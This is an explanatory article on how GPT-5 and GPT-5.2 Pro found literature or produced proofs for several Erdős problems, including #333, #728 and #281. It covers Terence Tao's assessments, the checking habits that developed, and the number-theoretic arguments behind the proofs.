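# Terence Tao's assessment of GPT-5.2 Pro's solution to Erdős problem #281

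## Erdős problems and what "open" meant before January 2026

The website erdosproblems.com listed Erdős problem #281, a question in number theory, as open until 17 January 2026, when Neel Somani posted a proof written by OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2 Pro. Terence Tao, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles and probably the best-known living mathematician, called it "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of AI solving an open problem. Almost immediately, people found a way to prove the same result from older theorems, and Tao reclassified the solution in his public record of such results. Both of his judgments depend on the website's meaning of "open", which is weaker than the word suggests, and on habits of checking that its users had developed, with some embarrassment, in the last three months of 2025.

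### Erdős, Bloom and Tao

Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, was a Hungarian mathematician who wrote more than 1,500 papers and left behind thousands of questions, most of them in number theory, combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging finite things) and graph theory (the mathematics of networks). He posed them in papers and letters and often offered his own money for a solution, $10 or $25 for a small question and thousands for one he thought hard. Some became central problems in their fields, while others are minor, and it is not clear that anyone but Erdős ever spent much time on them.

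Thomas Bloom, an English mathematician now at the University of Manchester, had trouble keeping track of which of Erdős's questions people had answered and which they had forgotten. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, he began a list for his own use in early 2023 and put it online as erdosproblems.com, with ChatGPT writing the code. An "Erdős problem" now usually means a question that Erdős posed or popularised and that has a number on Bloom's site. Bloom writes in the site's FAQ that he wants to collect the interesting problems, not every one Erdős wrote down, and that he has sometimes reworded statements he found hard to understand. He hoped that modern techniques would clear away the obscure questions and leave "a core of interesting, difficult problems".

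In August 2025 Bloom added a comment thread to each problem, and people began to use the site to work on problems as well as look them up. That November, Wouter van Doorn, who works for a customer-service company and had almost finished a master's degree in mathematics, posted progress on problem #1102. Tao replied the same day that the argument had a flaw, but after a quick exchange van Doorn convinced him that it did not. Tao has commented on many of the problems and checked other people's arguments, and he maintains the underlying database with Bloom. He also started a wiki on GitHub that records what AI has contributed to the problems.

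### How a problem comes to be open

A problem is open on the site if Bloom does not know of a solution. He attaches a disclaimer to open problems saying that the status "reflects the current belief of the owner", and he advises visitors, "Do not assume that an 'unsolved' problem is in fact unsolved". Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, and Mark Sellke, who had taken leave from academia to work at OpenAI, wrote in their chapter of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) that "open" in practice means roughly that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find it. The label therefore does not indicate whether anyone has tried to solve the problem.

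Such searches fail easily. The problem numbers are recent, so searching for one finds nothing from before the site existed. A solution may use another field's vocabulary and never mention Erdős. Solutions to the more obscure problems can also go unnoticed because, as Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* points out, they are rarely worth submitting to a journal and rarely attract citations. As a graduate student, Sawhney himself spent some time on what is now problem #490 and recommended it to fellow students as a beautiful question, before he found that a paper from the 1970s, unhelpfully titled "On a problem of P. Erdős", had settled it.

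The database also has finer labels, which complicate any count. Huschenbeth (2026), in *Open Erdös Problems Milestone*, notes that the site colours a problem red, for open, if its status is "open", "verifiable" or "falsifiable". A "verifiable" problem is an unsolved one that a finite computation could in principle prove true, and a "falsifiable" problem is one that it could prove false. Sawhney and Sellke counted 685 open problems among the 1,105 on the site on 31 October 2025. The open total falls more slowly than problems are solved because the list keeps growing. A snapshot of 17 October 2026 in *Erdős problems in the AI era* has 645 open or unresolved out of 1,221.

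### October 2025: ten solutions that already existed

One evening in October 2025, Sawhney was browsing the site and noticed problem #339, which looked too approachable to still be open. It concerns density, the long-run share of the integers that lie in a set (the even numbers have density 1/2). Erdős and Ronald Graham considered a set A of positive integers such that every sufficiently large integer is a sum of at most r members of A. They asked whether the integers that are sums of exactly r different members must make up at least some fixed positive share of the numbers from 1 to N, for all large N. Their question appeared in a 100-page paper with roughly 700 citations, any of which might have held the answer. Sawhney gave GPT-5 Pro, then OpenAI's strongest public model, a screenshot of the problem's page, and the model returned a reference to a solution on the first query.

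Sawhney and Sellke then ran the same kind of search on every open problem and found published solutions to ten, including #339. Some were hard to find. Christian Pommerenke had solved #1043 in a 1961 paper, in a brief comment between two theorems. Even the standard review of the paper missed the comment, and most of the work behind it was in an earlier article in German. A 1984 paper settled #515 by proving a more general result about a different class of functions, without mentioning Erdős or the problem. Sawhney and Sellke report that the references were generally accurate and easy to check.

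The trouble came from how people at OpenAI described this. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025) gives the order of the posts. On 12 October Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at the company, wrote that the model had "solved" #339 "by realizing it had been solved 20 years ago", which was fair. Sellke followed with the ten problems, which he called "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", all open for decades. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". He explained that GPT-5 had found papers he had not known about, and that an open status meant only that "I personally am unaware of a paper which solves it". *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (Nusca, 2025) reports that Demis Hassabis, head of the rival laboratory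 Google DeepMind, called the affair "embarrassing", that Weil's post disappeared, and that OpenAI staff who had spread it apologised.

GPT-5 had done what Sawhney and Sellke asked of it. As people repeated the claim in later posts, they mistakenly changed "listed as open" to "unsolved". Bloom himself thought the searches were impressive and a real addition to the site. According to The Decoder, Tao thought the most immediate use of AI in mathematics was tedious work like this, and that there had so far been only isolated progress on hard open problems.

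As a result, Bloom, Tao and others began to note on a problem's page when searches with GPT-5 and other models had found no solution in the literature. Sawhney and Sellke call such a note a "soft certificate". It makes the label "open" somewhat more reliable, though a model can also miss a paper.

### Problem #333 at Christmas

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025 in three versions, Instant, Thinking and Pro, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.2 with cutting-edge math capabilities* (2025). Pro, the most powerful, is a general-purpose language model that can write out a proof in ordinary mathematical prose. OpenAI's *Advancing science and math with GPT‑5.2* (2025) describes a case in which researchers gave the model an open question in statistical learning theory without an outline or intermediate steps. The model produced the proof, and the researchers checked it and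 wrote it up. In discussions of Erdős problems, an "autonomous" solution is one produced this way, with the AI supplying the mathematical argument and people only posing the problem, prompting and checking.

Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and his friend Liam Price, who had studied some mathematics at college but did not finish, spent that December giving the model batches of open Erdős problems. They found that it made little progress when they told it a problem was unsolved, so they worded their prompts to make the problems seem easier than they were. Early on 25 December, Barreto posted a proof for problem #333 and described it, to the best of their knowledge, as the "first case of an LLM fully autonomously resolving an Erdős problem" that no human had resolved before.

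The problem concerns a set A of positive integers with density zero. It asks whether there is always a set B such that every member of A is a sum of two members of B, while the number of members of B up to N is o(√N), meaning that it becomes negligible next to √N as N grows. The comparison is with √N because a set of m numbers has about m²/2 pairs, so producing every integer up to N as a sum of two elements takes on the order of √N elements. The hope is that a sparse A needs far fewer.

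The answer to #333 is no, and Erdős had in effect proved this with Donald Newman in a 1977 paper. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) spell out the deduction in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*. Theorem 2 of the 1977 paper concerns sets of n integers chosen from 1 to N. For almost all such sets, any B whose pairwise sums cover the set has at least n/log N or √N/2 members, whichever is smaller. If n is about N^0.6, the sets are sparse, since N^0.6 is a vanishing share of N, but for large N the smaller bound is √N/2, so almost all of them still need a B with at least that many members. Let A be the union of sets that need such a large B, one placed between N and 2N for each N in a very rapidly growing sequence. A has density zero, but any B whose pairwise sums cover A must have on the order of √N members at each of those scales, so its size never becomes negligible next to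 √N.

Another user pointed to the 1977 paper within hours. Feng and colleagues, a team led from Google DeepMind, write that the correction came from them. They had run their own research agent, Aletheia, on 700 open problems between 2 and 9 December, and it had already found the reference. Erdős and Graham evidently overlooked the theorem when they posed the problem, according to a remark on the site's page for *Problem #333*, so a question's appearance in a later book or paper does not show that it was still open. Barreto admitted the mistake at once and asked the forum's members to put more effort into literature searches. "As someone who has fallen for this twice now, it's quite gut-wrenching," he wrote.

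This mistake differed from October's. GPT-5.2 Pro had produced an argument rather than a citation, and Barreto, relying on the problem's "open" label, had honestly described what he believed had happened.

### How Tao's wiki sorts the results

Tao's wiki separates such cases. Section 1 lists AI results on problems believed to be open, and Section 2 lists full AI solutions for which someone has since found an earlier human solution. Problem #728, which GPT-5.2 Pro solved in early January 2026, is an example from Section 1, because nobody had found the result in the existing literature when Tao announced it. Problem #333 is an example of what goes into Section 2, with the 1977 theorem as the earlier solution. The ten finds of October 2025 fit neither section, because GPT-5 located other people's proofs. Scientific American reported that AI had helped move roughly 100 problems to "solved" between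 October 2025 and February 2026, mostly through literature search.

Solutions in Sections 1 and 2 can be equally correct, and the AI may have worked in the same way. The sections differ in what the literature search has found so far, so a single comment with the right reference can move a result from Section 1 to Section 2. Feng and colleagues at one point counted nine new autonomous solutions, but reduced the count to five as they and outside experts examined the literature. They call their final classification "at best, an upper bound on novelty".

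A listing in Section 2 also doesn't settle whether the model rediscovered the older argument or reproduced it from its training data. Feng and colleagues read Aletheia's reasoning logs for three such solutions and saw no sign that it had copied the published ones, but they could not rule out that it had learned them in training. The worry has some basis. In a note included in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan describe how GPT-5 gave them an elegant proof about error-correcting codes. They thought it was new until they learned that Noga Alon had published exactly the same argument nearly three years earlier.

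### What a computer check covers

Many of the AI proofs on the site come with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. A person or program writes the statement of the theorem in Lean and then a proof of it, usually drawing on Mathlib, a large library of results already proved in Lean. Lean's core program, the kernel, accepts the proof only if each step follows. This removes the worry about subtle gaps, which is serious with text from a language model.

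Aristotle, built by the startup Harmonic, is an AI system that writes such proofs. *Aristotle* (2025) describes a search over possible Lean steps, combined with a component that drafts an informal proof, breaks it into small lemmas and translates each one into Lean. When some of the lemmas fail, the system revises the list and tries again. Aristotle produced formal solutions to five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. *Machine-Verifying Toom-Cook Multiplication with Integer Evaluation Points* (2026) explains that a user can also supply a file containing lemmas without proofs, which Aristotle tries to fill in while leaving the rest of the code alone. It therefore complements GPT-5.2 Pro, which can supply an argument in prose for Aristotle to turn into Lean.

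Lean's kernel cannot check whether the formal statement matches the question Erdős had in mind. On 30 November 2025, in a discussion among Lean users (Zulip Chat Archive, 2025), Bloom confirmed that an AI-written formal proof of problem #124 correctly solved a problem Erdős had asked "in at least one source". Feng and colleagues later described that formulation as flawed and the solution as a trivial reduction to known results. Their own experiment, which used human graders rather than Lean, suggests that such mismatches are common. Of the 200 answers they could mark right or wrong, 63 were technically correct, but 50 of these answered a reading of the problem that Erdős did not intend.

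The Lean kernel also doesn't search the literature. If Barreto and Price had posted a correct Lean proof of #333 on Christmas morning, it would have passed the check even though Erdős and Newman had already proved the result.

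## Problem #728 and the phrase "more or less autonomously"

Ten days after their disappointment with #333, Barreto and Price had an AI proof of problem #728, and this time nobody could point to an earlier solution. Tao wrote that AI had solved the problem "more or less autonomously", then discussed how fast AI can now write and rewrite mathematics. He made both remarks about #728, ten days before Somani posted the proof of #281, though summaries often attach them to #281. Erdős had misstated #728, and the AI needed two attempts to solve it.

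### The question and its repair

Problem #728 comes from a 1975 paper by Erdős, Graham, Imre Ruzsa and Ernst Straus. It concerns integers a, b and n for which a!·b! divides n!·(a+b−n)!, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) explains that the question is how large the gap k = a+b−n can be. Erdős had already shown that under the stricter condition that a!·b! divides n! alone, the gap is at most a constant multiple of log n. The extra factor (a+b−n)! makes the condition easier to meet, so it is natural to ask whether the gap can now be any constant multiple of log n.

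The version on Bloom's site required a and b to be larger than εn, for some small fixed ε, and the gap to be larger than C log n. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 728*, an entry in a collection of problems stated in Lean, notes that this version is trivial because it sets no upper limit on the gap. If b equals n, the gap is a, and a!·b! equals n!·(a+b−n)!, so the first divides the second. For example, when n = 10, a = 7 and b = 10, both products are 7!·10! and the gap is 7, while log 10 is about 2.3. Choosing a = b = n gives a gap of n, which eventually exceeds any multiple of log n.

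The repaired question is whether, for any positive constants c₁ < c₂, there are a, b and n that satisfy the divisibility condition and have a gap between c₁ log n and c₂ log n. This excludes the trick, because with b = n the gap would be a, which is more than εn and therefore far exceeds c₂ log n once n is large. Sothanaphan's version of the theorem also requires both a and b to be between εn and (1−ε)n.

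One example is n = 10, a = 7 and b = 5. The product 7!·5! is 604,800, and 10!·2! is exactly 12 times that, so a gap of 2 is possible. If a rises to 8, the condition fails, because 10!·3! is 4.5 times 8!·5!.

### How the proof works

The proof considers only triples of the form n = 2m, b = m and a = m+k. The example above has m = 5 and k = 2. After some cancelling, the condition becomes that C(m+k, k) divides C(2m, m), where C(r, s) is the number of ways to choose s things from r. In the example, 21 divides 252.

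One number divides another if every prime p occurs at least as often in the factorisation of the second as in that of the first, so the proof can treat each prime separately. By Kummer's theorem, p occurs in the factorisation of C(2m, m) as many times as there are carries when one adds m to itself in base p. For example, 5 is 101 in binary, and adding 101 to itself produces two carries, so 2 occurs twice in the factorisation of C(10, 5), which is 252 = 2·2·63.

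C(m+k, k) is the product (m+1)(m+2)…(m+k) divided by k!. Dividing by k! removes enough factors of p that the number left is at most the number in whichever of m+1, …, m+k has the most. So it is enough to find an m for which adding m to itself produces at least that many carries, for every prime. In the failed example, where m = 5 and k = 3, one of the numbers is 8, which has three factors of 2, but there are only two carries. Sothanaphan calls such an unusually high power of a prime a "spike".

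Primes p larger than 2k always give enough carries. If p^J divides m+i for some i from 1 to k, then m is just below a multiple of p^J, so its last J digits in base p are all in the upper half of the range. Each of those digits forces a carry, which gives the J carries needed.

For primes up to 2k, the proof uses a counting argument. It takes a large number M, sets k to about c log M with c between c₁ and c₂, and considers every m from M to 2M. Such an m has about log M/log p digits in base p, and on average at least a third of them are large enough to force a carry. Since p is at most 2k, a typical m has at least on the order of log M/log log M carries. The highest power of p dividing any of m+1, …, m+k typically has a much smaller exponent, at most some multiple of log log M. A standard probability estimate shows that few values of m have far fewer carries than is typical. Unusually high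 powers of p are also rare, because a given m+i is divisible by such a power only if m leaves one particular remainder when divided by it. Sothanaphan adds up the exceptions for all primes up to 2k and finds fewer exceptions than candidates, so at least one m works. This holds for every large M, so there are infinitely many solutions.

The proof is short and uses standard tools. Tao pointed out on the forum that the same argument gives a stronger result, allowing gaps as large as exp(c√log n) for a small constant c, which grows faster than any power of log n.

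### Two attempts and several write-ups

Barreto and Price started with the free version of ChatGPT and problems picked at random from the site, according to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*. An AI researcher then gave each of them a subscription to ChatGPT Pro. On 4 January 2026, Barreto announced a Lean proof of #728. GPT-5.2 Pro had written the argument in prose, and Aristotle had translated it into Lean. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* adds that the prose version had minor errors, which Aristotle fixed automatically.

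At that point the statement on the site was still vague, and Barreto had proved one reading of it. Forum members discussed what Erdős must have meant and concluded that the proof was only a partial result. On 5 January Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be upgraded to the version they had settled on. The model answered that it could, and Aristotle produced a second formal proof from the new response on 6 January.

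Some people on the forum thought the second attempt had relied on a human's mathematical observation, in which case the solution would not have been autonomous. Barreto replied that he had given the model no such observation. Tao vouched for this, and Sothanaphan writes that this helped settle the matter. KoishiChan, a forum member who had often found earlier solutions to problems that AI had supposedly solved, searched the literature and found none for #728.

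The phrase "more or less autonomously" seems about right for #728. The solution qualifies as autonomous in the site's usual sense, but posing the problem was a larger part of the work than it normally is. Taken literally, the problem as worded on the site could be answered with a = b = n. Forum members worked out which question deserved an answer and noticed that the first proof did not settle it. The claim that nobody supplied any mathematics also depends mostly on Barreto's account of his own prompts.

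Sothanaphan attributes the solution to GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle together, "operated by Kevin Barreto", but headlines tended to name only GPT-5.2 Pro.

A Lean proof is hard to read, so forum members began at once to turn this one into ordinary mathematics. On 6 January Boris Alexeev ran Aristotle again on its own proof to simplify it. Sothanaphan, a software engineer, then worked with ChatGPT to extract a readable version, and ChatGPT wrote a large part of the text. Sothanaphan says he checked all of it by hand to the standard he would want for a journal submission, and rewrote substantial parts. He first submitted the write-up to a preprint server on 12 January and had a third version by 15 January. A version dated 27 January has a table that matches each lemma to its counterpart in the Lean file. It includes one lemma that the prose proof never uses, because the Lean proof uses it.

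### What Tao wrote on 7 January

Tao opened a five-part Mastodon thread about #728 on 7 January 2026. The number in the first post's address, listed by the link aggregator frontpage, encodes a posting time of 21:04 UTC that day. A summary titled *AI Solves Erdős Problem #728* (2026) has the same date.

In his first post, Tao wrote that AI had solved the problem "more or less autonomously", though "after some feedback from an initial attempt". The solution was "in the spirit of the problem", as the site's community had reconstructed it. To the best of anyone's knowledge, the result was not in the literature, though people had found similar results with similar proofs. Tao also explained that Erdős had misstated the decades-old problem and that a sensible reconstruction had existed for only a few months, which helped to explain why nobody had published a solution.

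Tao still described the result as showing a "genuine increase in capability" in recent months, in line with other cases in which AI had used existing methods to solve Erdős problems. He said he found the solution less interesting than "the emerging AI-powered capability to rapidly write and rewrite expositions" of it.

He was thinking of several forum members who had just used different AI tools to put the formal proof into plain language, fill in gaps and connect it to earlier research. According to The Decoder, Tao found one of the resulting texts "still somewhat clunky and 'AI' in feel", though readable enough to convey the main ideas. After further rounds of revision, he judged the text "within ballpark of an acceptable standard for a research paper".

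In the last post, Tao contrasted this with how mathematicians normally work. It takes them a long time to write even one readable manuscript. When a referee asks for changes, they mostly make local ones, such as a new proof of a single lemma, because reorganising the whole paper is laborious and likely to introduce errors. If AI can rewrite the text and a proof assistant such as Lean can verify the arguments, people can produce many versions of a proof, each as detailed as a particular reader wants. Tao still wanted a single official paper, with its most essential parts written mainly by humans, but he thought looser AI-generated versions could accompany it.

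The case of #728 supports Tao's view of drafting, since he already had several expositions to compare one day after the second Lean proof. It is weaker evidence about finished papers, because Sothanaphan was still revising three weeks later and had to check the text himself. Lean guarantees only the formal proof, and a prose translation can introduce new mistakes. Rewriting proofs quickly would be just as useful if a person had solved the problem, so Tao's remarks about it are little evidence of how hard #728 was.

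Tao later added a note to the thread saying that people had quoted parts of it out of context. He referred readers to the caveats on his wiki about drawing broader conclusions from AI's progress on Erdős problems.

### Pomerance's earlier paper

The similar results that Tao mentioned turned out to be very close to the AI's. Carl Pomerance, a number theorist at Dartmouth College, had studied the divisors of C(2m, m) in *Divisors of the middle binomial coefficient* (2014), published in the American Mathematical Monthly in 2015. He proved that for any fixed k, the number m+k divides C(2m, m) for almost all m, that is, for a set of density 1. He left it to the reader to show that the whole product (m+1)(m+2)…(m+k) also divides C(2m, m) for almost all m, as he recalls in *Remarks on the Middle Binomial Coefficient*. Like the AI's proof, his used Kummer's theorem and the random-looking behaviour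 of digits in base p.

C(m+k, k) divides that product, so the exercise already gives the divisibility needed for #728, but with a gap that stays fixed as n grows. An even older result comes closer. In 1968 the Swiss journal Elemente der Mathematik published solutions to a problem posed by Erdős. According to Sothanaphan, these solutions show that the whole product divides C(2m, m) for almost all m when k is a sufficiently small multiple of log m. This immediately implies that the answer to the repaired #728 is yes if c₁ and c₂ are small enough. It still had to be proved for larger constants.

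The result about the whole product is not enough for this last step, because Sothanaphan shows that it fails to hold for almost all m once k exceeds about 0.72 log m. The proof of #728 avoids this limit by dividing the product by k!, which removes most of the factors of small primes.

Forum members wrote to Pomerance about the proof, and he replied on 11 January. He thought he could obtain a similar result by modifying his old argument and adding a lemma identical to the one Sothanaphan uses to cancel k!. He then wrote this up in *Remarks on the Middle Binomial Coefficient*. He proved that for almost all m, C(m+k, k) divides C(2m, m) for every k up to exp(0.8√log m), which is far more than #728 requires. An earlier version of the note cites Sothanaphan's write-up and thanks him, Alexeev and Tao for comments.

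On 5 March 2026, Tao edited his thread to say that the methods in the AI results were "very similar" to those in Pomerance's 2014 paper. He added that the AI's solution was still the first to address #728 explicitly, in part because the problem's original statement was faulty.

The theorem therefore still counts as new. Nobody has found an earlier proof that covers all constants, whereas the negative answer to #333 followed from a theorem Erdős had published himself. The method is not new, and an expert who knew the older paper could adapt it within days of hearing the question. That paper might have been in GPT-5.2 Pro's training data, but no published account establishes whether it was. GPT-5.2 Pro found and carried out a modest extension of known techniques to a question that nobody seems to have asked Pomerance before.

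The same argument complicates any count of AI successes. AI solved problem #729 on 10 January and #401 on 11 January, again autonomously, and people then noticed that both follow from modifications of the proof of #728. Sothanaphan derives all three from a single theorem. They count as three solved problems, but they are much weaker evidence of mathematical range than three unrelated proofs would be.

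### How the remarks became attached to #281

The Decoder's full headline on #728 attributes to Tao a warning that "the win says more about speed than difficulty". The article was online by 16 January, the day before Somani posted his proof of #281, and it doesn't mention that problem. The headline is a paraphrase that combines Tao's point about speed in the Mastodon thread with his cautions about difficulty on his wiki and in a follow-up post, where he ranked solutions by how much AI had contributed. Tao was writing about how quickly people can produce and revise an exposition, but a reader who sees only the headline will probably think he meant how quickly the model found the proof.

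The Decoder then covered #281 in a separate article, *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*, which quotes Tao's verdict on that solution. The two articles have similar headlines and discuss the same model and mathematician. Both also include the figure "one to two percent". In the article on #728, it is Tao's estimate of the share of open Erdős problems that are simple enough for current AI tools to solve with minimal human help. In the article on #281, it is the success rate of AI attempts recorded in a database by Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven. Someone summarising the two articles together could easily apply "more or less autonomously" and the remark about speed to #281, which is probably how the confusion arose.

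## Problem #281 and the proof GPT-5.2 Pro gave

Problem #281, which Erdős and Graham posed in 1980, has little mathematical connection to #728, since it concerns remainders rather than factorials. The wording on Bloom's site already posed a definite question, so nobody had to fix it before giving it to a model. The difficulty lies in exchanging a limit and a density, a step that looks harmless but is not valid in general. GPT-5.2 Pro worked in a larger system than the integers, where the exchange is valid, and then carried the result back to the integers.

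### The question

A congruence class a mod n consists of all the integers that leave remainder a when divided by n, which is called the modulus. For example, the class 1 mod 4 contains −3, 1, 5 and 9. Each class has density 1/n. Given one class for each of several different moduli, the uncovered set consists of the integers that are in none of those classes.

A finite collection of classes that together contain every integer is called a "covering system". According to *On the Erdős Covering Problem* (2018), Erdős introduced the study of these systems in 1950. The classes 0 mod 2, 0 mod 3, 1 mod 4, 5 mod 6 and 7 mod 12 form one. The first two contain every number from 0 to 11 except 1, 5, 7 and 11, and the other three contain those. If we keep the same five moduli but choose the class 0 each time, the integers divisible by neither 2 nor 3 are left uncovered, which is a third of all integers.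 The uncovered density can therefore depend heavily on the choice of classes.

In 1980 Erdős and Graham also conjectured that if distinct moduli all lie between n and Cn, and n is large enough, the uncovered density stays above a positive constant that depends only on C. Five mathematicians, including Pomerance, proved this in 2007. Problem #281 instead concerns lists of moduli that leave almost nothing uncovered, whichever classes one chooses.

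Let n₁ < n₂ < n₃ < … be an infinite sequence of moduli, and let a be a choice of one congruence class aᵢ mod nᵢ for each i. Let U(a) be the set of integers in none of these classes, and let Uₖ(a) be the set of integers in none of the first k. The hypothesis is that U(a) has density 0 for every a. The question is whether, for every ε > 0, there is a single k such that Uₖ(a) has density less than ε for every a.

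The converse is easy. U(a) lies inside every Uₖ(a), so if the finite stages leave arbitrarily little, the whole list leaves density 0.

When the moduli are the primes, the answer is yes. Remainders on division by different primes are independent, so a residue class mod 2 leaves half of the integers uncovered, and one mod 3 leaves two-thirds of those. After 2, 3, 5 and 7, the uncovered density is 1/2 × 2/3 × 4/5 × 6/7 = 8/35, or 48 integers out of every 210, whatever the residues. The product shrinks to zero as the number of primes grows, but slowly. The primes below 100 leave about 12 percent, and getting below 1 percent takes all the primes up to roughly 2 × 10²⁴. Still, k depends only on ε, as the problem requires.

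The same reasoning works for any moduli, no two of which share a factor greater than 1, provided the sum 1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + … is infinite. The hypothesis of #281 forces this sum to be infinite, but when moduli share factors, an infinite sum is not enough. For example, the reciprocals of the even numbers 2, 4, 6, 8, … have an infinite sum, but choosing the class 0 for every modulus leaves all the odd numbers uncovered. A general proof has to handle such overlaps, and there is no simple formula for the density of the uncovered integers.

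### What Somani asked

Neel Somani founded Eclipse, a platform meant to let the Ethereum blockchain handle more transactions, according to *Mathematicians confirm that GPT-5.2 Pro solves Erdös problem* (Hüseynzadə, 2026). *GPT-5.2 Just Solved a 30-Year Math Problem* (Harvey, 2026) reports that he had used GPT-5.2 Pro the weekend before on problem #397, which asks whether a certain equation involving central binomial coefficients has infinitely many solutions.

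On Saturday 17 January, Somani gave the model #281, apparently by pasting in the problem unchanged. The model ran for 41 minutes and returned a complete proof in its first reply. Somani gave no hints and asked no follow-up questions, and he shared the conversation so others could check this. There is therefore better evidence that the model worked autonomously than there was for #728, where the evidence was largely Barreto's account of his prompts. However, readers can't tell from the shared conversation how many others came before it.

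Bloom's site published the argument with the note "Provided by Somani using ChatGPT", as Hüseynzadə quotes it.

### The trap

The hypothesis describes what the whole infinite list leaves, while the question is about finite stages. For a single choice a, U(a) can have density 0 even though the densities of U₁(a), U₂(a), U₃(a) and so on stay well above 0.

If the moduli are 3, 9, 27 and so on, we can list the integers as 0, 1, −1, 2, −2, 3 and so on. At stage i, we cross out every integer congruent to the i-th one in the list modulo 3ⁱ.

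| Stage | Integer to remove | Class crossed out | Density still uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 mod 3 | 2/3 ≈ 0.667 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 mod 9 | 5/9 ≈ 0.556 |
| 3 | −1 | 26 mod 27 | 14/27 ≈ 0.519 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 mod 81 | 41/81 ≈ 0.506 |
| 5 | −2 | 241 mod 243 | 122/243 ≈ 0.502 |

Stage i removes a set of density at most 1/3ⁱ, and 1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27 + … = 1/2, so the integers left after any finite number of stages have density at least 1/2. But the i-th integer on the list has been removed by stage i, so the set left uncovered by all the stages is empty and has density 0.

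This is not a counterexample to #281, because the powers of 3 do not satisfy its hypothesis. Choosing the class 0 every time removes only the multiples of 3 and leaves two-thirds of the integers. The example does show that, to prove the finite stages shrink for one choice of classes, a proof has to apply the hypothesis to at least one other choice.

A proof by the Chinese company DeepSeek's model does not account for this. In an online discussion of Somani's result, someone reported giving that model the same prompt and getting a proof much faster. The proof assumes that the answer to #281 is no, so for some ε every finite stage has a choice that leaves density at least ε. It correctly deduces that a single infinite choice must then leave at least ε at every stage. It then derives a contradiction with the hypothesis by asserting that the density of the set surviving all the stages equals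 the limit of the stage densities, and so is at least ε. The powers of 3 are a counterexample to that assertion.

The person who posted DeepSeek's proof had asked Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, to compare it with GPT-5.2 Pro's, and Opus had reported that the two were equivalent. Another participant then gave a counterexample to the false step, similar to the one above. A reader who did not know the field remarked that DeepSeek's proof was easier to follow, but this was because it omitted the hard part.

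### A larger set of integers

According to Okonkwo's *GPT-5.2 Pro Independently Proves 45-Year Number Theory Conjecture*, GPT-5.2 Pro's argument works in the profinite integers and uses Haar measure, a way of measuring sets there. A profinite integer assigns a remainder to every modulus, and these remainders must agree with each other. For instance, if it leaves 5 on division by 6, it must leave 1 on division by 2 and 2 on division by 3.

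Every ordinary integer gives such an assignment, but there are many others. One is the endless sum 1! + 2! + 3! + …, which is infinite as an ordinary number. Modulo 5, every term from 5! onwards is a multiple of 5, so the sum has the same remainder as 1 + 2 + 6 + 24 = 33, which is 3. The sum has a definite remainder for every other modulus for the same reason, so it is a profinite integer. Profinite integers can be added one modulus at a time, and in particular 1 can be added to any of them.

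Haar measure is the natural way to measure what share of the profinite integers lies in a set. It can be thought of as the probability that a uniformly random profinite integer is in the set. The class a mod n has measure 1/n, the same as its density among the ordinary integers, and shifting a set by a fixed number does not change its measure. An ordinary integer cannot be chosen uniformly at random, because each integer would need probability zero, and adding up zeros over a list of all the integers gives zero rather than one.

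The proof begins by replacing densities with measures. Each finite stage Uₖ(a) repeats with a fixed period, so it consists of whole congruence classes. For the moduli 2, 3, 5 and 7, it consists of 48 of the 210 classes modulo 210. Let Vₖ(a) be the set of profinite integers in the same classes. The measure of Vₖ(a) equals the density of Uₖ(a), which is 48/210 in this example.

Let V(a) be the set of profinite integers that survive every stage. When each set in a sequence contains the next, the measure of their intersection is the limit of their measures, a property that densities lack. So the measure of V(a) is the limit of the stage densities.

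For the powers of 3, this means that V(a) has measure at least 1/2 even though U(a) is empty. Both can hold because the ordinary integers have measure zero among the profinite integers. All the survivors are profinite integers that are not ordinary.

### The way back

The proof must still show that, under the hypothesis of #281, V(a) has measure zero for every choice a. Suppose V(a) has positive measure δ for some a. The hypothesis concerns only ordinary integers, and V(a) might not contain any, so the proof has to turn V(a) into a set of ordinary integers that the hypothesis covers.

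It does so with Birkhoff's ergodic theorem, which George David Birkhoff proved in 1931. The theorem applies to a space with a measure and a rule for moving its points that preserves the measure. The rule must also be "ergodic", which means that the space cannot be split into two parts of positive measure that points never move between. Then, for almost every starting point, the long-run share of time that the moving point spends in a set equals the set's measure.

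Here the rule is to add 1, which is ergodic. So for almost every profinite integer y, a share δ of the terms in the sequence y, y+1, y+2, … lies in V(a), and the same is true stepping backwards from y. For any such y, the ordinary integers t for which y+t lies in V(a) therefore have density δ.

These integers are the uncovered set of another choice of classes. Suppose the original choice crosses out 3 mod 7, and y leaves remainder 6 on division by 7. Then y+t is in the crossed-out class exactly when t is in the class 4 mod 7, since 6 + 4 = 10 leaves remainder 3. In general, y+t avoids the class aᵢ mod nᵢ exactly when t avoids aᵢ − y mod nᵢ. The profinite integer y has a definite remainder modulo nᵢ, so aᵢ − y mod nᵢ is an ordinary congruence class.

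The shifted classes are therefore one of the choices the hypothesis covers, and they leave a set of ordinary integers of density δ. But under the hypothesis, every choice leaves a set of density 0. This contradiction proves that V(a) has measure zero, so for each choice a, the densities of the finite stages shrink to 0.

The proof must allow y to be something other than an ordinary integer. In the example with powers of 3, shifting by an ordinary integer would leave the empty set empty, while almost every profinite y turns that choice into one that leaves density at least 1/2.

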